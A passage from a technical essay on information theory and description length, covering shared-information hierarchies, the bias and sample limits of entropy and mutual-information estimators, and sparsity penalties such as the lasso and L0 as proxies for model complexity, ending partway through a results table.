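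PCA did better than the sparse autoencoder when the shared information was which of 50 words came first, because the autoencoder used up a feature on each word. On random passages from the web, neither method did noticeably better than storing every word separately. Kirchner treated positions in the passage as the variables, and the positions in a random passage may have little in common.

These are reasonable first results for a way of comparing features. Kirchner did not test whether two good condensations of the same data agree, so the results are not evidence that concepts converge. Training two autoencoders from different starting points and comparing their features would be a direct test.

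### Factoring out what variables share

The theory of condensation provides a way to evaluate a filing system but does not explain how to find one. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (Ruthenis, 2025) proposes a procedure for this. For every group of variables, the procedure collects the information that each member carries on its own. It then removes whatever a larger group also shares and deletes any group that has nothing left.

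Let a, b, c, d and e be independent bits, and let X1 = (a, b, c), X2 = (a, b, d) and X3 = (a, e). All three variables share a. X1 and X2 share a and b, but a already belongs to the group of all three, so their group keeps only b. The other pairs share only a, so the procedure deletes their groups. The bits c, d and e stay with their own variables. The description now takes 5 bits instead of 8 and has a hierarchy with a at the top and b below it.

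In a toy shop, *a* might be what makes a product a toy, and *b* what makes that toy a toy car. Ruthenis points out that *b* need not mean anything by itself. It is a correction to "toy", and only *a* and *b* together describe a toy car. The variable *b* is also a natural latent for X1 and X2 once we hold *a* fixed.

Ruthenis regards this as a rudimentary outline of a theory. It assumes that shared information can be separated cleanly into its own variables, which fails even for two coins that agree nine times in ten. The number of groups also doubles with each additional variable, so 20 variables have more than a million groups.

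Synergy causes another difficulty. You can't tell from any single atom that it is part of a dog, so "dog" is not among the things that all the atoms share. For each group, Ruthenis therefore adds a variable that carries information about the group as a whole but none about any smaller part of it. For two fair coin tosses, this variable is their XOR. But any two of these three variables are independent, so the procedure finds nothing to remove and uses 3 bits to describe 2 bits of data.

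Ruthenis suggests that the extra bit may describe the type of system the data come from, and so belong to the model, but concedes that this idea "may be fundamentally confused". Ruthenis also expects that, in a world with clean abstractions, each variable in the hierarchy would correspond to one atom of a partial information decomposition. Some of those decompositions have negative atoms, which is an obstacle because no variable has an entropy of −1 bit.

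Condensation cannot handle the XOR triple perfectly either. A latent shared by A and B would have to be a function of each, and since A and B are independent, it would be constant. The same is true of the other pairs. Each bit therefore needs its own notebook, and a visitor who asks about all three must read 3 bits when 2 would be enough.

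## Why information is hard to estimate from samples

The examples with XOR triples and filing systems started from known probabilities. An analyst usually has only a table of observations and must estimate entropies from it. The simplest method is the plug-in estimate, which uses the observed frequency of each outcome in the entropy formula in place of its probability. On average, this method underestimates the entropy.

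### The bias of the plug-in estimate

Suppose we toss a fair coin twice and estimate its entropy from the observed frequencies. Half the time the tosses agree, and the estimate is zero, as it would be for a coin that always lands the same way. Otherwise there is one head and one tail, and the estimate is 1 bit. The average estimate is 0.5 bits, although the true entropy is 1 bit.

The cause is overfitting. The plug-in estimate is the code length per observation under the probabilities that fit the sample best. A code based on the true probabilities would average exactly H over many samples, but on any one sample the fitted code is at least as short. For large samples, the gap is about (f − p)²/2p nats for each outcome, added up over all outcomes, where f is an outcome's frequency and p its probability. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits.) The average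 of (f − p)² over samples of size N is p(1 − p)/N, so each outcome contributes (1 − p)/2N. With m possible outcomes,

average plug-in estimate ≈ H − (m − 1)/2N nats.

This is the same saving of about 0.7 bits per parameter that a flexible model gets from fitting noise, spread over N observations.

The bias is small when m is small, but m doubles with every binary variable. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 possible rows, and twenty have 1,048,576. Suppose an analyst records 20 independent fair coins 10,000 times. The table has at most 10,000 different rows, so the plug-in estimate of the joint entropy is at most log2 10,000, or 13.3 bits, instead of 20. The estimates for the separate coins are almost exactly 1 bit each, so the analyst would find a total correlation of at least 6.7 bits when the true value is zero.

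The formula for the bias fails here because it assumes that each outcome occurs many times. *To BEE or Not to BEE* (La Torre, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound of log2(1 + (m − 1)/N) bits, which holds for any sample size. For the 20 coins the bound is 6.73 bits, and the actual bias is close to that. A standard correction, Miller–Madow, adds (s − 1)/2N nats, where s is the number of different outcomes in the sample. Since s cannot exceed N, the correction is never more than 0.72 bits, so it removes only about a tenth of the bias.

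More elaborate corrections can disagree widely. La Torre and colleagues studied a short program that classifies a triangle from the lengths of its three sides, one of which is secret. They estimated how much the output reveals about the secret side to someone who knows the other two. From the same 500 runs, the plug-in method gave 0.004 nats and the Chao–Shen estimator, which allows for outcomes that have not yet occurred, gave 0.127. They then compared 18 estimators on randomly generated distributions with known entropies. Chao–Shen and a related method, Chao–Wang–Jost, approached the true values with the fewest samples. The 0.127 figure is therefore probably the better estimate for the triangle program, but it is not reliable.

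### How many samples the best methods need

In 1958 the mathematician Roland Dobrushin suggested that estimating an entropy should be easier than estimating every probability. Entropy depends on how many outcomes have each probability, not on which outcomes they are. An estimator can therefore work from the number of outcomes that occur once in the sample, the number that occur twice, and so on. For example, about half of the different words in Shakespeare's works occur only once, which suggests that he knew many words he never used in them.

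Valiant and Valiant, in *Estimating the Unseen*, used such counts to build a method that needs on the order of m/log m samples, and proved that no method can do better in the worst case. Wu and Yang (2014), in *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*, worked out how the smallest achievable error depends on m and N. They also showed that the plug-in method needs on the order of m samples. With far fewer than m/log m samples, every estimator has a large error on some distribution, because some distributions with different entropies produce samples that look nearly the same.

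| Binary variables | Possible rows, m | Samples for a plug-in bias of 0.1 bits | m / ln m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 7,400 | 148 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 7.6 million | 76,000 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 7.7 billion | 52 million |

The last column leaves out a constant factor, so it shows how the required sample size grows rather than the actual number of samples. The logarithm reduces that number, but each additional variable still nearly doubles it.

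These are worst cases, and *Data Amplification* (2019) notes that simple distributions often need far fewer samples. For example, if 20 variables all copy the same coin flip, only two of the roughly one million possible rows ever occur, and a few hundred observations are plenty.

An assumption about the data can also replace samples. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (2026) studies large populations of nerve cells, which have a huge number of possible joint responses. It assumes that the cells respond independently of each other once the stimulus is known. The analyst then needs each cell's response probabilities, but not the probability of every joint pattern. The estimate can be wrong if the cells influence one another.

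### Nearest neighbours

Measurements such as height or voltage almost never repeat exactly, so counting identical outcomes doesn't work. One can sort the values into bins, but the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of measurements in each sample. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) explain why in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*. Suppose each measurement has a range of size A, and the probability density has details as small as a. Then d measurements have (A/a)^d cells of side a, and resolving the details takes many more samples than there are cells. If A is ten times a, two measurements have 100 cells and ten have 10 billion.

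Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, avoid fixed bins. Their method, now a standard one, works as follows for N pairs (x, y):

1. For each pair, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where k is a small number such as 3. The distance between two pairs is the larger of their differences in x and in y.
2. Count how many points lie within that distance in x alone, and how many in y alone. Call these counts n_x and n_y.
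3. If x and y were independent, about n_x × n_y / N points would be close in both. Compare this number with k, the number that actually are.
4. Average the logarithm of the ratio kN/(n_x n_y) over all the pairs.

With 1,000 pairs and k = 3, counts of 50 and 60 give a ratio of 1, whose logarithm is zero, so there is no sign of dependence. Counts of 10 and 12 give a ratio of 25, or 4.6 bits. The actual formula replaces the logarithm with a similar function that corrects for small counts. Because the same distance applies to x, y and the pair, much of the error in the three entropies cancels. The distances are shorter where data are plentiful, so the resolution is finer there.

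In tests by Kraskov and colleagues, the estimate was zero for independent variables, apart from random fluctuations. *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* (Gao, Oh and Viswanath, 2016) later proved that it converges to the true value as the sample grows, but this can be very slow. The method assumes that the density is roughly constant across each neighbourhood, but if y nearly equals x, the points lie along a thin line and most of the neighbourhood is empty. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (2014) proves that the required sample size then grows exponentially with the mutual information. If two variables share 10 nats (14.4 bits) of information, estimating it to within 0.1 nats takes at least about 20,000 samples with k = 1.

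### Training a network to recognise real pairs

Neural estimators start from the observation that if x and y are dependent, a real pair differs from a shuffled one, in which x comes from one observation and y from another. A network called a critic gives each pair a score T(x, y). For any scores at all,

I(X;Y) ≥ (average of T over real pairs) − ln(average of e^T over shuffled pairs),

in nats. This is the Donsker–Varadhan bound. It becomes exact when T is the logarithm of how much more probable the pair is among real pairs than among shuffled ones. For the two coins that agree nine times in ten, an agreeing pair has a probability of 0.45 among real pairs and 0.25 among shuffled ones, so its ideal score is ln 1.8, or 0.588. The ideal score for a disagreeing pair is ln 0.2, or −1.609. The average over real pairs is 0.368 nats and the second term is zero. Since 0.368 nats is 0.531 bits, this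 matches the earlier calculation from entropies.

MINE, a method from 2018, trains the critic to make the right-hand side as large as possible, using averages over the sample. The average of e^T can be hard to estimate when the dependence is strong, because a few very rare shuffled pairs with enormous values of e^T can dominate the true average, and a finite sample will usually contain none of them. The estimate of the information is then too high, or varies widely from one batch of data to the next.

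InfoNCE, also from 2018, turns the task into a multiple-choice test. Take a batch of K real pairs. For each y, the critic scores all K values of x, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities q that each x is the right partner. The estimate is

log2 K + (average of log2 q for the right partner).

An InfoNCE estimate can't exceed log2 K bits, where K is the batch size, however much information the variables share. The estimate is zero if the critic guesses, giving each of the K candidates a probability of 1/K, and reaches log2 K if the critic gives the right partner a probability of 1. The limit is 7 bits for a batch of 128, and doubling the batch adds only one bit. When Abdelaleem and colleagues used batches of 128 on data whose variables shared 8 bits, the estimate levelled off near 7.

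According to *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019), InfoNCE varies little from batch to batch but is badly biased when the information is large, whereas NWJ, a relative of MINE, is unbiased with an ideal critic but highly variable. InfoNCE's ceiling does not matter if the true value is well below it. For instance, *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) applies InfoNCE to physical systems in which the information is at most a few bits.

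### The McAllester–Stratos theorem

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that a better bound would not solve the problem. Consider any method that turns N samples into a number and guarantees, for every possible distribution, that the number is no larger than the true mutual information with a probability of at least 99%. Whatever the actual distribution, the number will then be at most

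2 ln N + 5 nats

with a probability of at least 96%, provided N is at least 50. A million samples can thus guarantee no more than about 47 bits. Guaranteeing 100 bits would take some 90 trillion samples.

The mutual information of two discrete variables is never larger than the entropy of either one, so a guaranteed lower bound on the information is also a lower bound on the entropy. If we draw 1,000 samples from 10^30 equally likely outcomes, which have an entropy of about 100 bits, the samples will almost certainly all be different. But 1,000 samples from only 100 million equally likely outcomes, which have an entropy of 26.6 bits, will also all be different about 99.5% of the time. A method that gave a lower bound of 50 bits whenever all 1,000 samples were different would nearly always be wrong about the smaller set. To keep its guarantee, it has to give a low bound for the larger set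 too.

The general proof constructs a similar look-alike for any distribution with many outcomes. It replaces the rare outcomes with a fixed multiple of N² equally likely ones, enough to make repeats among them improbable. The 2 ln N in the theorem is the logarithm of N². McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the original MINE paper, which had claimed that the required sample size grows only polynomially.

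The theorem still allows accurate estimates of small amounts of information, guarantees that hold only under assumptions about the distribution, and good estimates that come with no guarantee. McAllester and Stratos suggest training one model to predict x on its own and another to predict x from y, then subtracting the second model's average code length from the first's. Each code length is an upper bound on an entropy, and a modest sample can establish such a bound even when the entropy is large. Kolmogorov complexity is also easier to bound from above than from below. The difference between the two code lengths is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the information, but in their tests on synthetic data it was closer to the truth than the neural lower bounds.

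### No best estimator

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compares nearest-neighbour methods, neural lower bounds and the newer method MINDE on data with known mutual information. MINDE uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. At each noise level, the network estimates the direction in which the probability density of x rises fastest, once with y as an extra input and once without. If y carries information about x, the two directions differ. MINDE weights the squared difference and adds it up over all noise levels to get the mutual information between x and y.

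No method was best in every case. With up to three dimensions per variable, nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than the neural lower bounds and needed much less computation. The lower bounds worked with as few as 500 samples when there was little information, but failed when there was a lot. MINDE did best when there was a lot of information and the variables had many dimensions, but it needed the most data and tended to overestimate when it had too little.

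From 100,000 samples of 64-dimensional normal variables, MINDE estimated the mutual information at about 100 nats, when the true value was 128. By the McAllester–Stratos theorem, no guaranteed lower bound could be much above 28 nats with that many samples. When Foresti and colleagues rescaled each coordinate to spread its values evenly over an interval, MINDE's estimate fell to about 50 nats. This rescaling does not change the mutual information, so an analyst without the true value could not have known which estimate to trust.

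Foresti and colleagues conclude that any method that assumes nothing about the distribution needs a sample whose size grows exponentially with the information. In their example, a random number between 0 and 1 falls into one of n equal intervals. The number and its interval share log n of information, and observing every interval takes at least n samples. The 128 nats in MINDE's result on normal variables consisted of only 2 nats for each of 64 independent pairs of coordinates, so that result need not contradict their conclusion. Foresti and colleagues' analysis of MINDE suggests that the exponential growth in sample size depends on the information per coordinate and on how smooth the distribution is.

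Rounding errors also affect estimates. Two normally distributed variables have a mutual information of 6.56 nats if their correlation is 0.999999, and 7.71 nats if it is 0.9999999. Changing the correlation by less than one part in a million therefore changes the mutual information by 1.15 nats (1.7 bits), and computers that store numbers to about seven digits can barely represent such a small change.

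Compressing the data first often helped. In one test, pairs of photographs had only the type of object in common, so they shared at most 2.3 nats of information. The neural lower bounds failed on raw pixels. After another network reduced each photograph to 16 numbers, these bounds and the method of Kraskov and colleagues were nearly exact, while MINDE was still off by up to 0.23 nats.

### Many dimensions, few of them relevant

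Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that the sample size needed to estimate information depends mainly on how many dimensions the dependence has, not on how many numbers each observation contains. They generated 10 pairs of hidden variables that shared 4 bits in total. Two fixed random networks then turned each set of 10 numbers into 500. With only 256 samples, fewer than the 500 observed dimensions, their procedure gave an estimate close to 4 bits.

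The same 4 bits were much harder to find when spread over 100 hidden pairs. Even with about 100,000 samples, the estimates recovered only part of the information, because each pair carried just 0.04 bits. With 500 hidden pairs, the estimates remained far too low. The success with 256 samples therefore depends on the information being concentrated in a few pairs, much as sparse methods assume that only a few terms matter.

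The procedure includes several checks for failure:

- Overfitting makes the estimate on the training data rise past the true value (with InfoNCE, until it reaches the ceiling), while the estimate on held-out data rises and then collapses. They stop where the held-out estimate peaks and report the training estimate from that point.
- The critic first reduces x and y to a few numbers each. They increase how many until the estimate stops rising.
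- They split the data into two, three and up to ten equal parts and repeat the estimate on each part. If the estimates change along a straight line as the parts get smaller, they extend the line back to an infinite sample. If the line is curved, they report that the estimate has failed.

The last check develops an idea from Holmes and Nemenman (2019). *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars* tested a nearest-neighbour estimator for bias in a similar way. On pairs of noisy images that showed the same handwritten digit, the full procedure gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs. The true value is log2 10, or 3.32 bits. On noisy colour photographs, estimates from networks trained from scratch were still rising at about 100,000 samples.

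These checks detect the most common problem, estimates that change with the sample size, but they would not detect a dependence between x and y that the critic misses at every sample size. For example, if y were an encrypted copy of x, the estimates would probably stay at zero and pass the checks.

### Three or more variables

For three variables, the O-information is the joint entropy plus the three separate entropies, minus the entropies of the three pairs. Each plug-in entropy is too low, and the errors do not cancel. Gehlen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in O-Information Estimation*, simulated independent variables, each sorted into k bins. The true O-information is zero, but the estimate is negative because the joint entropy, with k³ possible combinations compared with k² for each pair, has the largest error. By the bias formula, the estimate is about (k − 1)³/2N nats too low, which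 makes independent variables look synergistic.

With 50 bins and 10,000 samples, the average estimate was −3.11 bits, more than halfway to the lowest possible value of −5.64. For variables that really are synergistic, the error goes the other way. If the third variable is a function of the other two, the joint entropy is underestimated by as much as each pair's entropy. The formula adds the joint entropy once but subtracts three pair entropies, so the result is too high.

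Gehlen and colleagues examined health records of 1,684 people in Finland, using ten bins per variable. Simulated independent variables with the same sample size and bins had an average O-information of −0.377 bits, although the true value is zero. Subtracting an estimate of the bias brought this only to −0.142, so they recommend comparing every result with simulations of independent variables. Of the 20 most synergistic triples in the records, 90% included a ratio, such as the share of one type of fat in the total. These triples were synergistic because of how ratios are calculated and revealed nothing new about medicine. The strongest remaining triple had an O-information of −0.691 bits before bias correction and −0.592 after.

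Even three yes-or-no variables can require a lot of data. In *Cross-order induced behaviors in contagion dynamics on higher-order networks*, Danovski, Meloni and Starnini (2026) simulated an infection spreading through a network of 200 people and looked for synergy in small groups. They needed about 10,000 observations to see clear patterns in groups of three. Predicting one person's state from the previous states of all three involves only 16 combinations, so the bias at that sample size is at most about a thousandth of a bit. They presumably needed so many observations because the effects were small. In larger groups, the number of combinations also becomes a problem, since it doubles with each added person.

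## Sparsity as a stand-in for description length

A model is sparse if most of the terms it could contain are zero. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every string, but non-zero terms are easy to count, so people often minimise the count and hope that the result also has a short description. For many statistical models it does, but a model with few terms can still take many bits to describe, and very few bits can be enough even for a model with a million terms.

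### The code length of a sparse model

Suppose that a patient's blood pressure is a weighted sum of p measured variables plus noise, and that only k of the weights, or coefficients, differ from zero. To describe this model, we state which k variables it uses and then give their coefficients. There are "p choose k" possible sets of variables, so identifying one takes log2 of that number. By the earlier rule of thumb, each coefficient takes half of log2 n bits when there are n data points. The model therefore takes about

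log2 (p choose k) + (k/2) log2 n bits.

With 1,000 variables, 10 non-zero coefficients and 10,000 data points, the choice of variables takes 78 bits to encode and the coefficients take 66. A dense model needs no bits for the choice of variables, but its 1,000 coefficients take about 6,600 bits. The 990 unnecessary coefficients would fit some of the noise, but this would shorten the encoded data by only about 700 bits.

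BIC doesn't count the bits needed to name the variables in the model. If a variable only has to save the 6.6 bits for its coefficient, about two of the 990 irrelevant ones will enter the model by chance. Naming an eleventh variable takes another 6.5 bits, and the probability that any irrelevant variable saves the combined 13.1 bits is only about 2%.

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Multitask Feature Selection* (Tomasik, 2009) uses a similar code with log2 p + 2 bits per variable, or about 12 bits here. The code can use only two bits for a coefficient because it expresses each coefficient as a multiple of its standard error. Coefficients that are hard to detect are usually two to four standard errors from zero, and much larger ones would be obvious under any reasonable penalty.

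### Why the count is hard to minimise

An L0 penalty adds a fixed amount to the model's squared error for every non-zero coefficient. Once we know which variables to use, fitting their coefficients is easy. But there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose 10 variables out of 1,000, and Natarajan proved in 1995 that finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard.

The proof turns a known hard problem into a search for a sparse solution. Suppose 300 people have to form 100 teams of three, and we have a list of acceptable teams. No known fast algorithm can decide, for every such list, whether it contains 100 teams that include everyone exactly once. The proof assigns a variable to each team on the list and an equation to each person, which requires the variables for the listed teams that include that person to add up to 1.

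Everyone needs at least one team with a non-zero variable, and each team covers only three people, so every solution has at least 100 non-zero variables. A solution with exactly 100 exists only if 100 teams cover everyone without overlapping. A fast method for finding the sparsest solution would therefore solve the team problem too. In *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems* (2019), Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues adapted Natarajan's construction to the version with a penalty and proved that the problem stays hard if coefficients cannot be negative.

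Many practical cases are easier. Branch-and-bound methods discard a group of subsets at once when they can show that none beats the best subset found so far. *Distribution-dependent Generalization Bounds for Tuning Linear Regression Across Tasks* (2025) reports that such methods have shown advantages over the L1 penalty for choosing variables.

One approximate method, iterative hard thresholding, adjusts all the coefficients to reduce the error, keeps the k largest, sets the rest to zero and repeats. *ParaDeAl* (2026) notes that this method converges slowly and that methods which adjust one coefficient at a time are generally much faster.

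### Replacing the count with a sum

The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values instead of the number of non-zero coefficients. This L1 penalty makes the problem convex, meaning that when two models are averaged, the error plus penalty of the result is never higher than the average for the two. Counting non-zero coefficients doesn't guarantee this. The coefficient pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have one non-zero entry each, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), has two. The sum of absolute values is 1 for all three. In a convex problem, any solution that is best among its neighbours is also best overall, so a search that always moves downhill cannot get stuck at a worse one.

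The table shows how three penalties change a single coefficient. The new value b minimises the sum of the penalty and half the squared distance between b and the unpenalised estimate. The penalty is 1/2 for any non-zero b under L0, |b| under L1, and b²/2 under L2.

| Unpenalised estimate | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

L1 moves every estimate towards zero by the same amount and stops at zero, so small coefficients disappear from the model. L2 makes them smaller without removing them. But L1 also shrinks the large coefficients, while L0 does not. A common remedy is the relaxed lasso, which uses L1 to choose the variables, then removes the penalty and refits their coefficients. Barth and von Petersenn (2025) adapt this method to neural networks in *Efficient compression of neural networks and datasets*.

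Since a code length corresponds to a probability, each penalty corresponds to a prior. The L1 penalty corresponds to the double-exponential prior, whose density falls by the same factor with each unit of distance from zero. A coefficient drawn from this prior is almost never exactly zero, but the lasso produces zeros because it returns only the most probable set of coefficients.

As a measure of code length, the L1 penalty grows too quickly as coefficients get larger. In the code for whole numbers that Tomasik describes, the number 1 takes 1.5 bits, 10 takes 7.4 and 100 takes 12.9, but the L1 penalty for 100 is a hundred times the penalty for 1. The penalty also depends on units. Measuring height in metres instead of centimetres makes the coefficient for height 100 times larger, so analysts usually rescale the variables to have the same spread.

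### When L1 finds the right terms

L1 can still recover exactly the right terms under some conditions. In *Robust Uncertainty Principles*, Candes, Romberg and Tao (2004) studied how to recover a signal whose values are mostly zero from only some of its frequency components. In one example, they measured a standard test image for medical scanners along 22 lines in the frequency plane. Setting the missing frequencies to zero produced severe artefacts. Among all the images that fit the measurements, the one with the smallest total change between neighbouring pixels matched the original exactly.

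To see why this can work, let f be the true signal and T the set of positions where it is not zero. Any other signal that fits the measurements is f + h, where h contains none of the measured frequencies. Measure the size of h by the sum of its absolute values. Outside T, adding h increases the signal's sum by the size of h there. Inside T, it reduces the sum by at most the size of h there. If more than half the size of every possible h lies outside T, then f has the smallest sum and L1 minimization finds it.

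Candes and colleagues proved that L1 recovers the signal with high probability if the measured frequencies are a random selection and the number of non-zero values is at most a constant times

(number of measured frequencies) / log N.

The constant in the proof is small, but L1 did better in simulations. For signals of a few hundred to a few thousand values, it succeeded more than 90% of the time when there were at least eight measured frequencies for each non-zero value.

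The frequencies have to be chosen at random because some sets of frequencies miss a sparse signal entirely. For example, a signal of a million values with a spike at every thousandth position contains only 1,000 frequencies. If we measure only the other 999,000, every measurement is zero, and no method can distinguish the signal from one that is zero everywhere.

Similar results hold when each measurement is a random weighted sum of all the values. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, credits Donoho and, independently, Candes and Tao with proving one such result. They showed that when the number of measurements is a fixed fraction of the number of values, L1 recovers every signal whose share of non-zero values is below some constant. Donoho and Tanner (2006) call this L1/L0 equivalence, because L1, an efficient method, finds the same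 answer as an exhaustive search for the sparsest solution.

Wainwright's own theorem covers noisy data. If the p variables are independent and normally distributed, and k of them matter, the number of observations at which the lasso starts to find the right set is about

2k ln(p − k) + k + 1.

It almost certainly fails with fewer observations and succeeds with more, provided the problem is large and the non-zero coefficients are not too small compared with the noise. The formula gives about 149 observations for 10 relevant variables out of 1,000, and 287 for 10 out of a million. The number of bits needed to name the variables grows similarly, from 78 to 178.

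### A failure with correlated variables

Real variables are often correlated, and the lasso may then choose the wrong ones however much data there is. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, give an example with three variables. The first two, x1 and x2, are independent, and the third is mostly a mixture of them:

x3 = (2/3) x1 + (2/3) x2 + (1/3) × noise.

The response is y = 2 x1 + 3 x2 + noise, so x3 is irrelevant. But one unit of x3 can replace two-thirds of a unit each of x1 and x2, which reduces the penalty from 4/3 to 1. With unlimited data, a lasso that minimises half the average squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values gives coefficients of 1.7, 2.7 and 0.3 instead of 2, 3 and 0. A weaker penalty makes the false coefficient smaller but does not remove it.

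If the true coefficients are −2 and 3, the problem disappears. Using x3 then reduces the penalty on x2 but increases the penalty on x1 by the same amount, so nothing offsets the penalty on x3.

Zhao and Yu turned this reasoning into a general test, the irrepresentable condition. For each irrelevant variable, one predicts it from the relevant ones, reverses the sign of the coefficient for any relevant variable whose true effect is negative, and adds up the coefficients. Given enough data, the lasso reliably finds the right set of variables if every such sum is strictly between −1 and 1. Except in borderline cases, it does not do so reliably if any sum falls outside that range. In the example, the sum is 4/3 when both effects are positive and zero when one is negative.

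They also generated 1,000 random correlation patterns for each of several problem sizes. With 32 variables, the condition held in 83% of cases when four were relevant and in 22% when eight were. With 256 variables, 64 of them relevant, it never held. Real correlations are not random draws, so these percentages don't measure how often the lasso fails in practice. An analyst cannot check the condition directly, since that requires knowing which variables are relevant.

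A wrong set of variables can still predict well. In the three-variable example, the lasso's errors add only 3% to the variance of the noise. Choosing the wrong set matters more to a scientist who wants to know which variables affect y. Zhao and Yu point out that searching all subsets with BIC or MDL would find the right set given enough data, but takes too long even for a moderate number of variables. One compromise is to narrow down the candidates with the lasso and then search the subsets of those that remain.

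### Sparse in one basis, dense in another

All these guarantees assume that the signal is sparse in a form of description we have already chosen. A pure tone recorded at 1,000 moments has almost no zero values, but it needs only two non-zero terms when described by frequency. A single click has one non-zero value in time but contains all 1,000 frequencies. No signal can be very sparse in both forms, because the number of non-zero values in time multiplied by the number in frequency is at least the length of the signal. A signal of one million values with a spike at every thousandth position exactly meets this limit, because it has 1,000 non-zero values in each form.

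Kolmogorov complexity hardly changes between the two forms, since a short program converts one into the other, so the tone and the click are both simple. But an analyst who uses sparsity has to know in advance which form suits the data. Candes and colleagues' scanner example worked because the test image consists of uniform regions, so few neighbouring pixels differ, although many pixels are not zero. The analyst could instead choose the basis after seeing the data, but then the bits needed to describe the basis have to count too, because any signal is a single term in a basis that contains it.

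The choice of terms also affects whether a sparse model can express synergy. If each variable may depend on at most one other, the model cannot contain the XOR triple. If the limit is three, it cannot contain a bit that records whether nine coin tosses included an odd number of heads. Writing tails as 1 and heads as −1 makes that bit the product of the nine values, a single term. With tails as 0 and heads as 1, the same function needs 511 terms. It can also help to add intermediate variables that record whether the number of heads was odd after two tosses, after three and so on, since each of these depends on only two others.

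### What a count leaves out

A matrix with a million identical non-zero entries is not sparse, but a short loop can print it. Counting non-zero terms can also understate description length when the terms are scattered. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with ones along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere is just as easy to describe, but if the same number of ones are in random positions, stating where they are takes about 11,400 bits. An L0 or L1 penalty is the same for the diagonal and random matrices.

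Counting nonzero weights also ignores how many digits each weight has. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, point out that a network could in principle memorise an entire collection of texts by storing it in the digits of one weight, and still be extremely sparse.

Donoho, Kakavand and Mammen, in *The Simplest Solution to an Underdetermined System of Linear Equations*, considered recovering a signal by choosing the solution with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity instead of the sparsest one. They proved that when each of d measurements is the sum of a random selection of the signal's values, nearly all such sets of measurements allow this rule to recover every signal with a complexity of less than about d/2 bits, however many non-zero values the signal has.

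The proof is a counting argument. If two different signals of complexity at most K bits gave the same measurements, their difference would be a non-zero signal of complexity at most about 2K bits, and every measurement of it would be zero. For any particular non-zero signal, a random measurement is zero with probability at most 1/2, so all d measurements are zero with probability at most 2^(−d). Only about 2^(2K) signals are simple enough to be the difference, so if 2K is well below d, almost certainly no non-zero signal among them gives zero on all d measurements.

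With enough measurements, this rule would recover a long row of identical nonzero values, even though the signal is fully dense. But no algorithm can apply the rule in general, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable.

### Counting the weights of a neural network

Sparsity tracks complexity much more closely when the terms are the weights of a network that can run any program. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and can use as much memory as they need. Each weight is a multiple of a fixed step, up to a maximum size. For functions of high complexity K, the smallest possible total weight, measured in those steps, is close to K / log2 K. This holds whether the total is a sum of absolute values or of squares.

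By this formula, a function with a complexity of a million bits needs about 50,000 steps, or about 20 bits each. A single weight's value can hold only a few bits, so most of the information comes from which weights are non-zero. A large but repetitive pattern needs few weights because the network can generate it with a loop. The theorem concerns the best possible network and does not show that training would find it.

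Ordinary networks need a cruder calculation. The rule of half a logarithm per parameter assumes that different parameters always give different predictions. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) notes that this is false for neural networks. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves the predictions unchanged. Barth and von Petersenn therefore multiply the number of non-zero weights by a fixed number of bits, though they acknowledge that this misses symmetries and other patterns among the weights.

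The number of nonzero weights does not change smoothly, so gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot minimise it directly. Barth and von Petersenn tried the relaxed lasso and a penalty of 1 − e^(−β|w|) on each weight w, with a large β. This penalty is close to zero for tiny weights and close to 1 for large ones, so it resembles the count more closely than L1 does, but it is not convex. They trained a transformer with 308 million weights on Wikipedia text and added the size of the stored weights to the size of the encoded text.

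| Method | 300 MB of text | 6,160 MB of text |
|---|---|---|
| LZMA2, a file compressor | 241 | 4,958 |
| 308 million weights, no penalty | 1,270 | 2,060 |
| Best smaller network, no penalty | 70 | 1,080 |
| 308 million weights, relaxed lasso | 61 | 971 |

Most of the improvement over the large network without a penalty comes from having fewer weights to store. The relaxed lasso still reduces the total by 10–13% compared with the best smaller network, which suggests that training a large network and removing weights can work better than starting with a small one.

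### L1 against an explicit description length

Abudy and colleagues compared L1 and L2 with an MDL objective. They used small recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and predict the next. For each of six artificial languages, they had a network whose probabilities were exactly or almost exactly correct. They then searched for better networks under each objective, starting from a population that included this one, to see whether the search would keep it.

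In their MDL objective, the model's code length covers the network's units, connections and weights. Each weight is encoded as a fraction, so 1/10 has a shorter code than 1117/50,000, even though 1/10 is the larger number. The search made random changes to the networks and favoured those with better scores, for up to 25,000 generations. The table shows the percentage by which the code length of the test data exceeded the theoretical optimum.

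| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some a's, then as many b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| The same, then as many c's | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Matched brackets, one kind | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
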